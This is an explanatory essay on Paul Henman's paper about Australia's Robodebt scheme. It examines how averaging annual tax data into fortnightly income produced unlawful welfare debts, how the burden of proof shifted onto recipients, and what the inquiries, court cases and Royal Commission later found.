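# Paul Henman's paper "The computer says 'DEBT'" on Robodebt and government by algorithm

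## What did Henman's paper examine, and how did the debt system work?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that raised debts, largely by computer, against people who had received social security payments. It ran from early 2015 to late 2019. The scheme used data matching to compare the income that current and former recipients had declared to Centrelink, the government programme that pays benefits, with the income their employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). If the tax figure was higher, the recipient had to explain the gap or risk a debt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which then ran Centrelink, automated most of this work in 2016, and by Christmas it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Journalists soon reported on recipients who had declared everything correctly but were given a debt anyway.

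### The paper and its evidence

Paul Henman's *The computer says 'DEBT'* uses Robodebt as a case study of "government by algorithm", his phrase for public administration that runs on automated rules. Under four headings, it examines how the algorithm performed against its purpose, how it changed Centrelink's administration, how it affected recipients, and how it became political. Henman, then a sociologist at the University of Queensland, wrote the short paper for the Data for Policy conference, and it went online as a preprint on 4 September 2017. The title plays on "the computer says 'no'", a catchphrase from the television comedy *Little Britain*. Henman had been writing about computers in government since the mid-1990s. His earlier work included an article on whether computerisation saves governments money, another that described computer technology as a political player in social policy,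 and a 2010 book on electronic government.

Henman's evidence came from press reports, two public inquiries in 2017, and his knowledge of Centrelink's law, procedures and computer systems from two decades of work in the area. He had no access to the program code or case data, and he interviewed nobody. He acknowledges the lack of access, writing that outsiders can usually study such systems only through their reported effects and "abstract accounts" from governments and others.

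The two inquiries gave Henman more information than newspapers could. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported on one in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies, and Glenn's staff examined individual complaints, visited DHS and read its planning documents. A Senate committee ran the other inquiry. It held nine public hearings and received 156 submissions and more than 1,400 emails, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of the committee's report.

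A careful reader can use material like this to reconstruct the system's rules, compare them with the Social Security Act, and work out who had to do what at each step. Henman's paper is strongest when he does this. The same material cannot yield an error rate, because people who write to a newspaper or a Senate committee are not a sample of everyone who got a letter. It is also a poor guide to what officials knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, which was one of Henman's main sources. A Royal Commission had already found that the same official, at a meeting in January 2017, kept quiet about legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on the scheme's method. Henman could not have known any of this, or that the advice came with a false explanation when it did reach the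 Ombudsman.

Some of the evidence from inside the system came out six years later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* include a technical study by the consultancy Deloitte and maps showing how data moved between the ATO and DHS and how DHS turned it into debts.

Henman writes "Robodebt" throughout, but he mostly describes one stage of it, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI). According to the *Letters Patent* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began with pilots in early 2015 and a manual programme from July 2015. The OCI ran from July 2016 to 10 February 2017, followed by Employment Income Confirmation until the end of September 2018 and then Check and Update Past Income. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone, and in May 2020 that it would refund the debts it had raised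 that way (Manthorpe 2021, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*). DHS had already replaced the OCI with a renamed version, with some fixes, seven months before Henman's preprint appeared.

### From a mismatch to a debt

Centrelink calculates payments fortnightly. Recipients report what they earned each fortnight, and once their earnings pass a threshold, the payment shrinks as the earnings grow. Employers, by contrast, had to give the ATO only one total per worker for the financial year. All the errors in the calculation stem from this difference in time scale. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, the second chapter of the Senate report, states that about half of the income records the ATO passed on in 2016 covered a full year of employment and the other half covered part of a year.

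DHS began by sending the ATO a file of people who had received income support in a given year. The file included names, birth dates and past addresses but no tax file numbers, because the law restricts their use. According to Glenn, DHS sent about 80 million identities and received about six million matches. The 80 million is several times Australia's population, presumably because one person can appear under several names and addresses. DHS then cleaned the matched records and discarded trivial differences, such as an employer's name with and without "Pty Ltd". It ranked the remaining discrepancies by the size of the income gap and the time the person had spent on benefits. Each year, DHS identified roughly 300,000 discrepancies as likely overpayments.

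None of that was new in 2016. DHS had been matching data with the ATO since 1991 and had used employer-reported pay records since 2004, and Glenn was satisfied that the OCI left the matching itself unchanged. The OCI changed what happened after the matching found a discrepancy.

For each one released into the OCI, the system sent a letter to the recipient's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last address on file. The letter set out the ATO's figures and a deadline for the recipient to confirm them online. Until 20 January 2017, it included no telephone number. This first letter did not demand money, so the figure of 20,000 letters a week is not a count of payment demands. Henman puts the word "debt" in inverted commas when he cites that figure.

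Recipients who logged in went through several screens of ATO data. They could accept the figures or correct them by entering their employers, pay amounts and pay periods. Those who did not log in got a reminder. If they still did nothing, the system spread the ATO total evenly over the period for which the employer had reported employing them. It also filled in an average for any fortnight that a recipient had left blank. Once every fortnight had an income figure, the system recalculated what Centrelink should have paid. If Centrelink had paid more than that, the excess became a debt.

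The system then automatically sent a debt notice, in some cases with a recovery fee added, and recovery began. Centrelink could withhold up to 15 per cent of a current recipient's payments. With former recipients, it generally tried to negotiate a repayment plan first. If that failed, it could take the money from their next tax refund or pass the debt to a private collection agency.

### What officers used to do

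Under the older process, a DHS compliance officer checked a discrepancy before raising a debt. The officer first sent the recipient a legal notice requiring payslips or similar documents. If these did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer generally wrote to the employer, using statutory powers to obtain payroll records, and typed the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator. DHS guidelines allowed officers to average an annual income only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real one. In 2010, about a quarter of the discrepancies led to no debt recovery after DHS contacted the recipient.

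It was also slow and expensive. Officers investigated the 20,000 highest-risk discrepancies out of about 300,000 each year, because DHS lacked the staff to investigate the rest. DHS kept the records from 2010-11 onwards, and by 2015 it had a backlog of several years' discrepancies and a proposal to review all of them.

DHS changed its procedure before it introduced the OCI. From July 2015, in what Glenn calls the interim process, officers manually handled about 100,000 discrepancies under the procedure that DHS was designing the OCI to follow. They no longer asked employers for records when calculating a debt, and they no longer sent recipients legal notices. If a recipient failed to answer, or answered incompletely, the officer averaged the tax data. Averaging had been a last resort, but it became the standard response a year before the OCI took over the task. This makes it harder to blame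 the algorithm, and it fits Henman's wider view that the organisation and the software have to be studied together.

The Ombudsman's own project team drew a similar conclusion in a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. The team identifies two changes from the manual process: recipients now had to collect and enter nearly all of the historical pay data, and the system used averages when they did not. DHS could have kept using its powers to get exact figures, but it settled for approximate ones. The team calls that decision "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", since it spared officers the work of obtaining payroll records case by case.

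The OCI could send as many letters in one week as officers had previously opened investigations in a year, although a letter only started a case, whereas an officer's investigation was the whole of one. In an estimate supplied in March 2017, DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in the financial year 2016-17, some 39 times the old number. Henman cites a count of 217,403 notices issued up to that month. If each notice stands for one intervention, DHS had reached little more than a quarter of its estimate with most of the financial year gone. The OCI was also a modest part of Centrelink's debt work at first. In 2016 it accounted for about 127,000 of the nearly 1.6 million people who received debt notices of any kind, although DHS had released only a trial batch of 1,000 cases before September.

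### A system-level bureaucracy

Henman calls this kind of organisation a system-level bureaucracy, a term from Dutch public administration research. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observe that street-level officials, who deal with individual people and have room to judge their cases, have vanished from some large agencies, where system analysts and software designers have become the key actors. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later described the older arrangement as "unit production", in which every case involved human judgement. In a system-level bureaucracy, judgement shifts to the people who write the rules, who exercise it once for everybody. The choice to use an average when a recipient did not respond is a clear example.

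Henman calls Robodebt "akin to" this type. He points out that it was more than a single algorithm, and that Centrelink had automated several of its parts long before. Officials still moved cases from one part to the next until the OCI connected the parts. In his account, once the connected process had started, it ran without any input from officials.

Henman's description is slightly too strong. When the OCI could not accept evidence a recipient had entered, it flagged an "error", and a compliance officer reviewed it and sometimes assessed the whole case by hand. Recipients could also ask for a reassessment or an internal review. After February 2017 DHS sent many more cases to officers, including any in which the recipient disputed part of the assessment. Henman's description does fit recipients who never replied or who simply accepted the ATO's figures, and there may have been a great many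 of them. In the 2015 pilot only 40 per cent of recipients contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead on the ATO data. If recipients responded no better to the OCI's letters, most cases went through without an official.

The Deloitte partner who led the technical study for the Royal Commission found that Robodebt used a "relatively basic" form of automation and no artificial intelligence, The New Daily (2023) reported.

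The concept borrowed from Bovens and Zouridis fits Robodebt poorly on one point. They thought that information technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, and worried instead about the discretion of the system's designers and about fairness in difficult cases. A computer will apply a rule to every file in the same way, but that perfects the law's implementation only if the programmed rule matches the statute.

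## Was the income calculation wrong?

Henman argues that the OCI's rule did not match the Social Security Act. He describes two faults that led it to raise debts against people who had reported all their income correctly. It sometimes counted one employer as two, and it used average income in a test that the Act bases on what a person earned in each fortnight. He cites ABC journalists, who had reported both faults by March 2017. He adds the conclusion, based on his knowledge of the Act, that the algorithm "failed to correctly apply the law".

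### One employer under two names

Recipients often gave Centrelink the everyday name of their employer, while employers reported wages to the ATO under a registered business name. Glenn gives the example of someone who declared income from "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's. When the system failed to link the two names, it treated the wages as coming from two jobs. A person who had earned and declared $8,000 would then appear to have earned $16,000. Henman writes that the system doubled such people's income exactly, which is true if they had only one employer. If they had others, it doubled only the pay from the job with mismatched names.

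Compliance officers used to catch these cases by looking up the employer's business number or asking the recipient. The OCI dropped that check, and DHS later restored it. By early 2018, DHS was instructing officers to check names and business numbers in case a recipient had declared the income under another name, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) from a later court case. Neither Henman nor Glenn counts the people affected, so it is unclear how common the fault was.

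Henman suggests that a more sophisticated algorithm could have recognised the two names as one employer. He is probably right, since software can search a business register as well as an officer can. But no software could have fixed the averaging, because an annual total does not show how much a person earned in each of the 26 fortnights.

### How averaging creates debts and hides them

As a simplified example, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of earnings doesn't affect the payment, and each further dollar cuts it by 50 cents, so the payment reaches zero when earnings reach $1,100.

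A casual worker earns $1,300 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit for them. In the other 13 fortnights of the year she has no work and correctly receives the full $500 benefit each time. Her employer tells the ATO that it employed her all year and paid her $16,900. The system averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives $650 a fortnight. A recipient who earns $650 in a fortnight should lose $275 of benefit, half of the $550 above the free amount. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $275 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, a debt of 13 × $275 = $3,575, although she owes nothing.

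Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose someone is on the benefit all year, earns $200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declares none of it. In each working fortnight, the benefit should have been reduced by $50, half of the $100 earned above the free amount, so the true overpayment is 13 × $50 = $650. But the total of $2,600 averages out at $100 a fortnight, which is exactly the free amount, so the system finds no debt.

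The direction of the error depends on where averaging moves the income. In the casual worker's case, it moved wages from fortnights when she had no benefit to lose into fortnights when she did. In the second case, it moved earnings from fortnights above the free amount into fortnights below it. Sometimes the errors cancel, so the total is right even though each fortnight's figure is wrong. For example, a person on benefit all year who earns $300 and $700 in alternate fortnights should lose $100 and $300, but the average of $500 gives a loss of $200 every fortnight. The average is correct for every fortnight only if the wage is steady. The real rules were more complicated and included credits that let recipients offset some of their earnings after a period without work.

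The calculation also depended on the dates of employment that the employer had reported. The OCI averaged income over that period, though Henman writes as though it always averaged over a whole year. If the casual worker's employer had reported only the 13 fortnights she worked, the average would have been $1,300 a fortnight, all of it would have fallen outside her time on benefit, and she would have had no debt. But some of the reported periods were wrong or misleading. Glenn describes a student who works for two weeks in every holiday break, but whose employer reports one continuous job from the first day to the last.

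One complaint he investigated closely resembles the first example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed Newstart, the unemployment benefit. Her former employer's record showed her working there for the whole of 2010-11. The OCI averaged her pay across the year and raised a debt of $5,874.53, which DHS eventually cut to zero.

Glenn asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, and it had not. He found that averaging had favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others, but DHS could not say how many were in each group or how large the errors were.

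### The Ombudsman's defence of the calculation

Glenn's April 2017 report, however, contradicted Henman on accuracy. He examined the rules programmed into the OCI and was satisfied that its debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". The rules covered leave payments, allowances and income credits as the law required. If a recipient entered the right earnings for each fortnight, the OCI could calculate the correct debt. DHS used averages only to fill gaps, and could make a new decision whenever better information arrived.

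Glenn also rejected critics' claim that the system had an error rate of about 20 per cent. That figure was the share of cases in which DHS asked a recipient about a discrepancy, received an explanation and raised no debt. Glenn replied that DHS was entitled to ask, and that the rate under the old manual process had been similar, between 17 and 26 per cent in the years to 2010.

He was right that the 20 per cent is not an error rate, because it counts questions that ended without a debt, not wrong debts. For the same reason, it is no evidence that the debts DHS did raise were correct. It excludes recipients who never answered and whose income the system then averaged. The comparison with the manual process is also weaker than it looks. Officers had already worked through the discrepancies with the highest risk scores, and Glenn notes that the remaining ones may have included more that would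 turn out not to be debts. If so, the share of cases ending without a debt should have risen. It stayed level, which may mean that the OCI was turning some discrepancies into debts that an officer with payroll records would have dismissed.

Glenn lists five complaints in which DHS reassessed the debt. The total fell from about $16,200 to about $1,200, and two of the debts were reduced to zero. Five people who complained to an Ombudsman cannot represent everyone with a debt, but their cases show that a debt "accurate on the available information" could be far from the correct amount. The $3,575 debt in the first example would also count as accurate by Glenn's test, since the system calculated correctly from the figures it had.

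Henman deals with all this in one bracketed sentence. He reports that, according to the Ombudsman, the algorithm worked correctly with appropriate data but substituted averages for missing data. The summary is fair, but he leaves out the argument about the 20 per cent and does not say why Glenn's view doesn't change his own. The use of averages explains why. Under the Act, the calculation depends on what a person earned in a particular fortnight. When DHS did not know this, the OCI used an average and treated it as a finding, but even correct arithmetic could not make that average evidence of what the person earned.

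DHS warned in its own guidelines that an averaged result might be wrong if income had varied, and added, "Evidence is required to support the claim that a legally recoverable debt exists." Glenn quoted that passage but did not recommend that DHS stop averaging. He recommended clearer letters, an evaluation of the OCI and more thought about the risk of recovering too much.

### Can an average prove a debt?

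The Senate committee objected on legal grounds in June 2017, three months before Henman's preprint appeared. It wrote that DHS had to prove a debt before claiming it, and that this ruled out using averages to "manufacture a fortnightly income". Henman quotes from the same paragraph when he discusses the burden of proof. Peter Hanks also published an article on administrative law and "robot debt recovery" in 2017. Henman's own legal point takes up a few sentences and cites no section of the Act.

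Terry Carney made the case in detail. He was an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney and a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions. Carney (2018), in *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, begins with the rate of payment, which the Act sets by a person's actual gross income in each fortnight. No provision lets DHS use a notional average instead.

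He then asks what happens when nobody knows the actual income. Social security law has no formal burden of proof like the one in a lawsuit. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court held that the decision-maker has to be satisfied of the relevant facts. Carney argues that if the decision-maker cannot be satisfied, the existing position stands. For someone Centrelink has already paid, that position is that there is no debt, and DHS needed enough evidence to change it.

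An average could not supply that evidence, for two reasons. First, it does not show what a person earned in any single fortnight unless their income was constant, just as Australia's average annual rainfall does not show when there was a drought or a flood. Second, a serious allegation needs stronger proof under *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision that warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Carney thought that an allegation of debt was serious enough to need stronger proof, because it carries a stigma and can damage a person's credit.

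The *McDonald* judgment also contains the best argument for DHS. One of the judges accepted that if a person alone knows certain facts and does not produce evidence of them, a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable inference. This might seem to apply to a recipient who ignored several letters about a large discrepancy, but many recipients could not produce payslips up to seven years old, and some never got the letters. Even a justified suspicion that someone had under-reported income would not show in which fortnights, or by how much, and the debt depended on both.

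Carney makes two claims that are too strong. He writes that Glenn's report showed most averaged debts to be greatly inflated, but a handful of complaints is not enough to show that. He also says that the true debt could be almost anything between zero and the alleged amount, but the second example shows that it can be higher. Neither error weakens the legal argument, which requires only that an average does not establish what someone earned in a given fortnight.

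He thought the tribunal should normally set an averaged debt aside and send the case back for DHS to recalculate from real fortnightly earnings. He did not conclude that everyone with an averaged debt owed nothing. By the time he wrote, about 18 months after the OCI began, tribunal members had ruled against averaged debts. In his experience DHS did not appeal against those rulings, so the legal question never reached the tribunal's second tier. Because the first tier's decisions were also not public, DHS could keep averaging despite repeated losses.

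### Amato and Prygodicz

Deanna Amato, a recipient, eventually took the question to the Federal Court. She had received Austudy, a payment for students, for about three months in 2012. According to the agreed facts, her employer had reported paying her $24,811 in the 2011-12 financial year. DHS divided this by 366 days and multiplied it by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced her declared income with that figure and concluded that she owed $2,924.28.

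DHS calculated this debt in February 2018, after the OCI had ended, and a compliance officer did the averaging with a software tool. The officer also telephoned Amato twice and ticked a box to confirm a check of her records. Having a human make the decision did not fix the legal problem, because the officer followed the same rule. DHS had told Glenn that since the early 1980s it had averaged incomes when it lacked details, long before anyone automated the step.

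After Amato sued in June 2019, DHS used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank. The employer's information arrived within a week. It showed that DHS had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight, but underpaid her by $3.81 in another and by $482.83 in a third. Overall, DHS had underpaid her by about $485.

The government conceded the case in November 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, reports in its *Explainer* (2019) that the government accepted that raising the debt from averaged ATO data, adding the penalty fee and seizing her tax refund were all unlawful. The court made its orders by consent, without a full hearing. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a note with the orders explained that DHS had "no probative material" to show that the average reflected her actual fortnightly income. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt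 unlawful* quotes the note's conclusion that the finding of a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". That conclusion is close to Carney's argument, but the court reached it with the government's agreement and did not have to rule on a defence.

*Amato* concerned one person. The class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* covered about 648,000, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement on 11 June 2021. Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The court declared that a debt decision was "not validly made" if four things were true:

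- the person's payment depended on fortnightly income;
- DHS assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- it relied only on ATO data, without evidence of a steady wage or other support for the assumption;
- it got the fortnightly figure by averaging income over a longer period.

The declaration is about what DHS could prove, so the $1.763 billion presumably includes some real overpayments, in amounts that DHS never established. The declaration also did not cover everybody who had a Robodebt. According to a summary that the Federal Court of Australia (2021) issued with the judgment, about 202,000 people were in categories that got no money from the settlement, because DHS had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements or similar records.

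In May 2020 the government estimated that it would repay about 373,000 people $721 million for 470,000 debts, as Carney (2020) records in a later talk. It had refunded $707.9 million by the time the parties settled, and the settlement added $112 million, including legal costs.

### The advice from 2014

In 2021 Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

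The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which had wider powers to obtain documents, reported two years later and reached a harsher view. It agreed about the calculation, finding that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Act. It called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place", in a passage reproduced by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia. The Commission also records that the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts based even partly on averaging. This decision went further than the court's declaration, which covers only decisions based solely on ATO data, and further than Carney's proposal to recalculate.

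The Commission differed from Murphy on what officials knew. In June 2014, DHS set out the essentials of the scheme in an internal minute that did not mention the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services (DSS), on whose behalf DHS paid benefits, learned of the plan that October and asked its own lawyers about it. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the lawyers advised in November that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". DSS did not pass the advice on, according to the broadcaster SBS, and DHS began its pilots a few months later.

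Government lawyers had therefore made the legal objection almost three years before Henman did, and before the scheme had raised any debts. Catherine Holmes, who led the Commission, later described "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light", in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Henman, working from published sources, wrote of "misunderstandings in law", which was too generous to some of the officials involved.

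## How did the system shift the burden of proof, and what did that do to people?

An average turned into a debt only if nobody replaced it with real figures, and the OCI left that work to the recipient. Henman lists five changes to Centrelink's administration that made the work harder:

- DHS removed officers from the process and told them not to correct suspected errors.
- It narrowed recipients' contact with Centrelink to an online form.
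- It treated silence as agreement.
- It required recipients to disprove their debts.
- It withheld its calculations and the evidence it held.

Henman sums these up with a phrase from the Senate committee, a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness". Procedural fairness is the legal requirement that people know the case against them and can answer it before a decision is made. The burden of proof, by contrast, is the duty to establish a disputed fact, which here was whether a debt existed. From February 2017, DHS made its procedure fairer with clearer letters and a better website, but these changes did not oblige it to prove the debts.

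### Officers and the online form

Henman relies on a whistleblower's account in The Guardian for the claim that officers had orders to leave mistakes alone. A leaked DHS memo, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, supports part of it. DHS told service staff in the memo that they "must not process activities" relating to the OCI and that customers "must be encouraged to self-manage".

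Glenn found a less absolute rule, under which front-line staff had to send people online first but could refer anyone in difficulty to a compliance helpline. In practice, this message often did not get through. A man he calls Mr J rang on 5 December 2016 about a debt of $92.28. After 47 minutes, a staff member told him that the calculation seemed wrong and that he did not need to do anything. Two days later he received a letter asking him to pay. DHS dropped the debt after he gave his earnings orally, then refused him compensation, saying he had suffered no financial loss.

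DHS staff deliberately left the telephone number out of the letters to force people online, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The predicted savings depended on keeping recipients away from officers. Yet nobody had tested the screens with users before the launch.

Ms D, another of Glenn's complainants, had payslips, a tax return and a diary of her hours, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She asked online for a reassessment and got a text message at two the next morning upholding the debt. An officer eventually looked at her payslips and cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

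Glenn's report shows that recipients could ask for an internal review by telephone, in writing or in person, as well as online, so Henman overstates the restriction when he writes that they had to lodge appeals online. The difficulty was knowing about these options. A Tasmanian legal centre told the Senate committee that people had to use specific wording to ask for a reassessment.

### Twenty-one days

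The first letter gave recipients 21 days to respond. The OCI treated continued silence as agreement with the ATO's figures.

Henman reports that DHS acknowledged sending more than 6,500 of the 217,403 notices it had issued by March 2017, about three per cent, to outdated addresses. Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery* puts the figure at 6,600 and adds that about 5,000 people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. Neither figure includes letters that reached the right account but went unread. Ms G had a myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and DHS sent its letters there. She found them days before she gave birth, after DHS had raised the debt.

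Responding to the letter could harm people as much as ignoring it. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed the ATO's annual figure because it was correct. The OCI then averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which DHS later reduced to zero. The letter had included a request to "confirm" his income but no warning of how the system would use his answer. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76 per cent of those subject to the OCI. That percentage implies a total of about 131,000 people, which presumably covers only finished cases and not everyone who had received a letter.

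This default is harder to defend because the estimates were usually inaccurate. O’Brien and Chen (2024), in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, report that pilot testing had found errors in 95 per cent of averaged cases, most of them overstating the debt.

The system also added a recovery fee of ten per cent. Under the Social Security Act, the fee was a penalty for people who, without a reasonable excuse, withheld details of their income or gave false ones deliberately or recklessly. The OCI checked for an excuse by asking whether any "personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. If the person answered no, or did not answer, it charged the fee.

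Glenn saw that this question was flawed because people who believed they had declared everything correctly would naturally answer no, and they had to answer before they knew they had a debt. The casual worker in the earlier example, who owed nothing, would have paid $357.50 on top of her false debt of $3,575.

### Finding the proof

Recipients who wanted to correct an average needed records from as far back as 2010, but DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. After the OCI began, DHS changed its advice to keeping records indefinitely, too late for anyone who had already thrown theirs away. Glenn says the ATO required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years, while Henman gives the period as five.

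Some employers had closed or had changed their payroll systems, and others had paid in cash. Glenn also mentions recipients whose former employer was a relative or partner, sometimes a violent one. Staff told several complainants that they could use only payslips, although DHS had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available.

DHS could have avoided these difficulties by using its legal power to obtain records from employers and banks. Glenn lists the end of requests to employers among the main efficiencies DHS expected from the OCI. The work of getting records passed to recipients, who had no power to compel anyone to provide them.

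DHS sometimes asked people for evidence that Centrelink already held. Ms H spent weeks looking for proof that she had left the job on which her averaged debt was based. Her old employer had changed hands several times and could not help, and DHS told her that contacting the business was her responsibility. Yet Glenn found a document on her file showing that Centrelink had rung the employer on 6 December 2010 and confirmed her last day. Her case supports Henman's complaint that the process disregarded such evidence. It also shows that putting an officer back into the process was not enough, because a compliance officer reviewed her case in November 2016 and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year.

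Recipients also struggled to find out what they were supposed to disprove. Henman writes that DHS did not explain how it had calculated a debt. The calculations were in an internal spreadsheet called Multical. According to Parliament of Australia, two people obtained their spreadsheets after considerable effort, while a legal centre in Launceston had no trouble getting them for its clients. A lawyer in Brisbane who made a freedom of information request for a dyslexic client received a printout full of acronyms and passed it to a large law firm, whose lawyers could not understand it either.

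### Who has to prove a debt?

Henman writes that Robodebt reversed both the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" and the principle that a creditor must prove a debt.

The presumption of innocence protects people accused of criminal offences. A debt notice is not a finding of guilt, because a recipient can owe Centrelink money without having done anything wrong, for example when Centrelink itself made a mistake. The comparison better fits the recovery fee, which depended on the recipient's conduct. The Royal Commission similarly took the view that DHS needed compelling evidence that a person had failed to report a change in income before it could charge a penalty, and that an average did not provide that evidence.

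Henman's point that creditors must prove what they are owed is enough to support the argument about the debts. The president of the Law Society of South Australia told the Senate committee that Centrelink had to prove its claims like anyone else who says they are owed money. Carney's more careful version, that DHS had to be satisfied that a debt existed, supports the same conclusion.

Unlike an ordinary creditor, DHS could take money out of a person's benefit without going to court, but that power did not allow it to presume that the debt existed. The committee went too far when it wrote that no other party may assert a debt and make the other side disprove it, since Australian tax law does roughly that to taxpayers who dispute an assessment. But Parliament put that rule in a statute, and DHS had no equivalent for averaged debts.

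DHS had always asked people to find evidence of their income, as Glenn agrees, but the OCI changed what happened when they could not. Under the older process, an officer wrote to the employer. Under the OCI, the system used the average, and the recipient's failure to find a payslip became the basis of the debt. DHS denied that anything had changed. An official told the committee that "the onus of proof was the same in the manual system" because DHS had always asked for this evidence.

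### Was it the automation?

DHS made the most important of these changes before the algorithm was running, though Henman attributes them to the algorithm. In the interim process of 2015-16, officers already averaged the tax data of recipients who did not answer within 21 days, and that rule shifts the burden of proof whether a person or a computer applies it.

Automation still made things worse. Recipients of the interim letter were asked to call, and Glenn points out that everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The OCI removed that conversation and also reached people much faster.

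The order of events does not fully rule out the software as a cause, either, because the officers were following rules that DHS had designed for the OCI. The software also mattered because of the plan's scale. The original proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. At 20,000 investigations a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through them. DHS could have hired more officers, but their wages would have reduced the $1.7 billion that the government expected to save over five years from the wider package, most of it from this measure. It seems that both the policy and the automation were needed to meet the savings target and to produce Robodebt on that scale.

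### Collection

DHS referred the debts of former recipients to private collectors. The national auditor, ANAO, describes these collectors as agents whom the government had contracted since 1996 and paid a commission on what they recovered. Henman is therefore wrong to write that DHS "on sold" the debts. DHS still owned them, remained responsible for them, and could take them back. In mid-February 2017 it recalled all the OCI debts it had referred.

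DHS referred 56,504 debts to collectors, or 42 per cent of the OCI debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017. Parliament of Australia records that DHS had earlier told the Senate committee that it referred about ten per cent of its debts in general, and later put the figure at about 20 per cent. DHS also told the committee that it used collectors only for former recipients who were not engaging with it. But Ms G had emailed DHS on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation. An officer tried once to ring her, and on 2 December the system referred her debt to a collector anyway. When DHS finally saw her payslips, it reduced the debt from $2,914.20 to $610.07.

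The commission rate was a commercial secret in 2017, but later figures suggest that collectors earned about 12 cents for each dollar they recovered. According to The New Daily (2023), DHS referred $955 million in debts to them over the life of the scheme, of which they recovered $97 million and earned $11.6 million. The ATO paid its own collectors a flat fee, which gave them less reason to press people hard.

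### What DHS changed in 2017

From February 2017, DHS sent the first letter and a reminder by registered post, and gave recipients 28 days from the day the letter arrived. Recipients no longer needed a myGov account. They could enter the net pay shown on their bank statements, and the system would estimate the gross amount. DHS also agreed to pause recovery while it reviewed a debt.

These changes improved procedural fairness, but Glenn's report is inconsistent about the ten per cent recovery fee. According to one passage, DHS no longer charges it automatically to people who have not been in contact. According to another, DHS still does so if it has asked for an excuse and received no answer. The Senate committee accepted that the automatic fee had ended, but if the second passage is right, people who did not reply were still charged it.

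Glenn also recommended that DHS use its powers to obtain records for people who had made a genuine effort to get them and failed, or who could not reasonably be expected to try. DHS accepted all eight of his recommendations. It resumed asking employers for records, but as an exception, for recipients who asked for help.

In Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, the Senate committee called for DHS to suspend the OCI, take back full responsibility for calculating debts from actual fortnightly earnings, and reassess every averaged debt using employers' records. It also saw a conflict of interest, because DHS collected more money when recipients found it harder to prove their income. The government rejected the report, according to iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*, and averaging remained the default for people who did not respond.

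### Harm to recipients

Henman's account of the harm comes from the press and the Senate inquiry. He reports that people paid debts they did not owe, that some went without food or travel or ran up credit card interest to make repayments, and that staff found recipients frightened and confused.

The testimony shows why people paid money they did not believe they owed. In South Australia, a legal service got a woman's debt reduced from about $14,000 to $7,000. It might have fallen further, but she was "so exhausted by the process" that she paid the rest. Students told their union that they feared a dispute would affect future payments. Any recorded debt, even a disputed one, also barred people from getting part of their benefit early. One age pensioner had relied on such advances to register her car, according to the Parliament of Australia.

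Some of the harm came from the effort of contesting a debt. Ms C had worked for several employers while studying. In January 2017 she wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, and had then lost her job because of the stress. She told Glenn's office that she had stopped dealing with Centrelink because of stress and anxiety. DHS eventually cut her debt from $4,386.09 to $507.55.

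Cases like these cannot show how common each kind of harm was, but the refunds give a better idea of how many people paid. O'Brien and Chen put the refunds at $746 million, returned to about 381,000 people.

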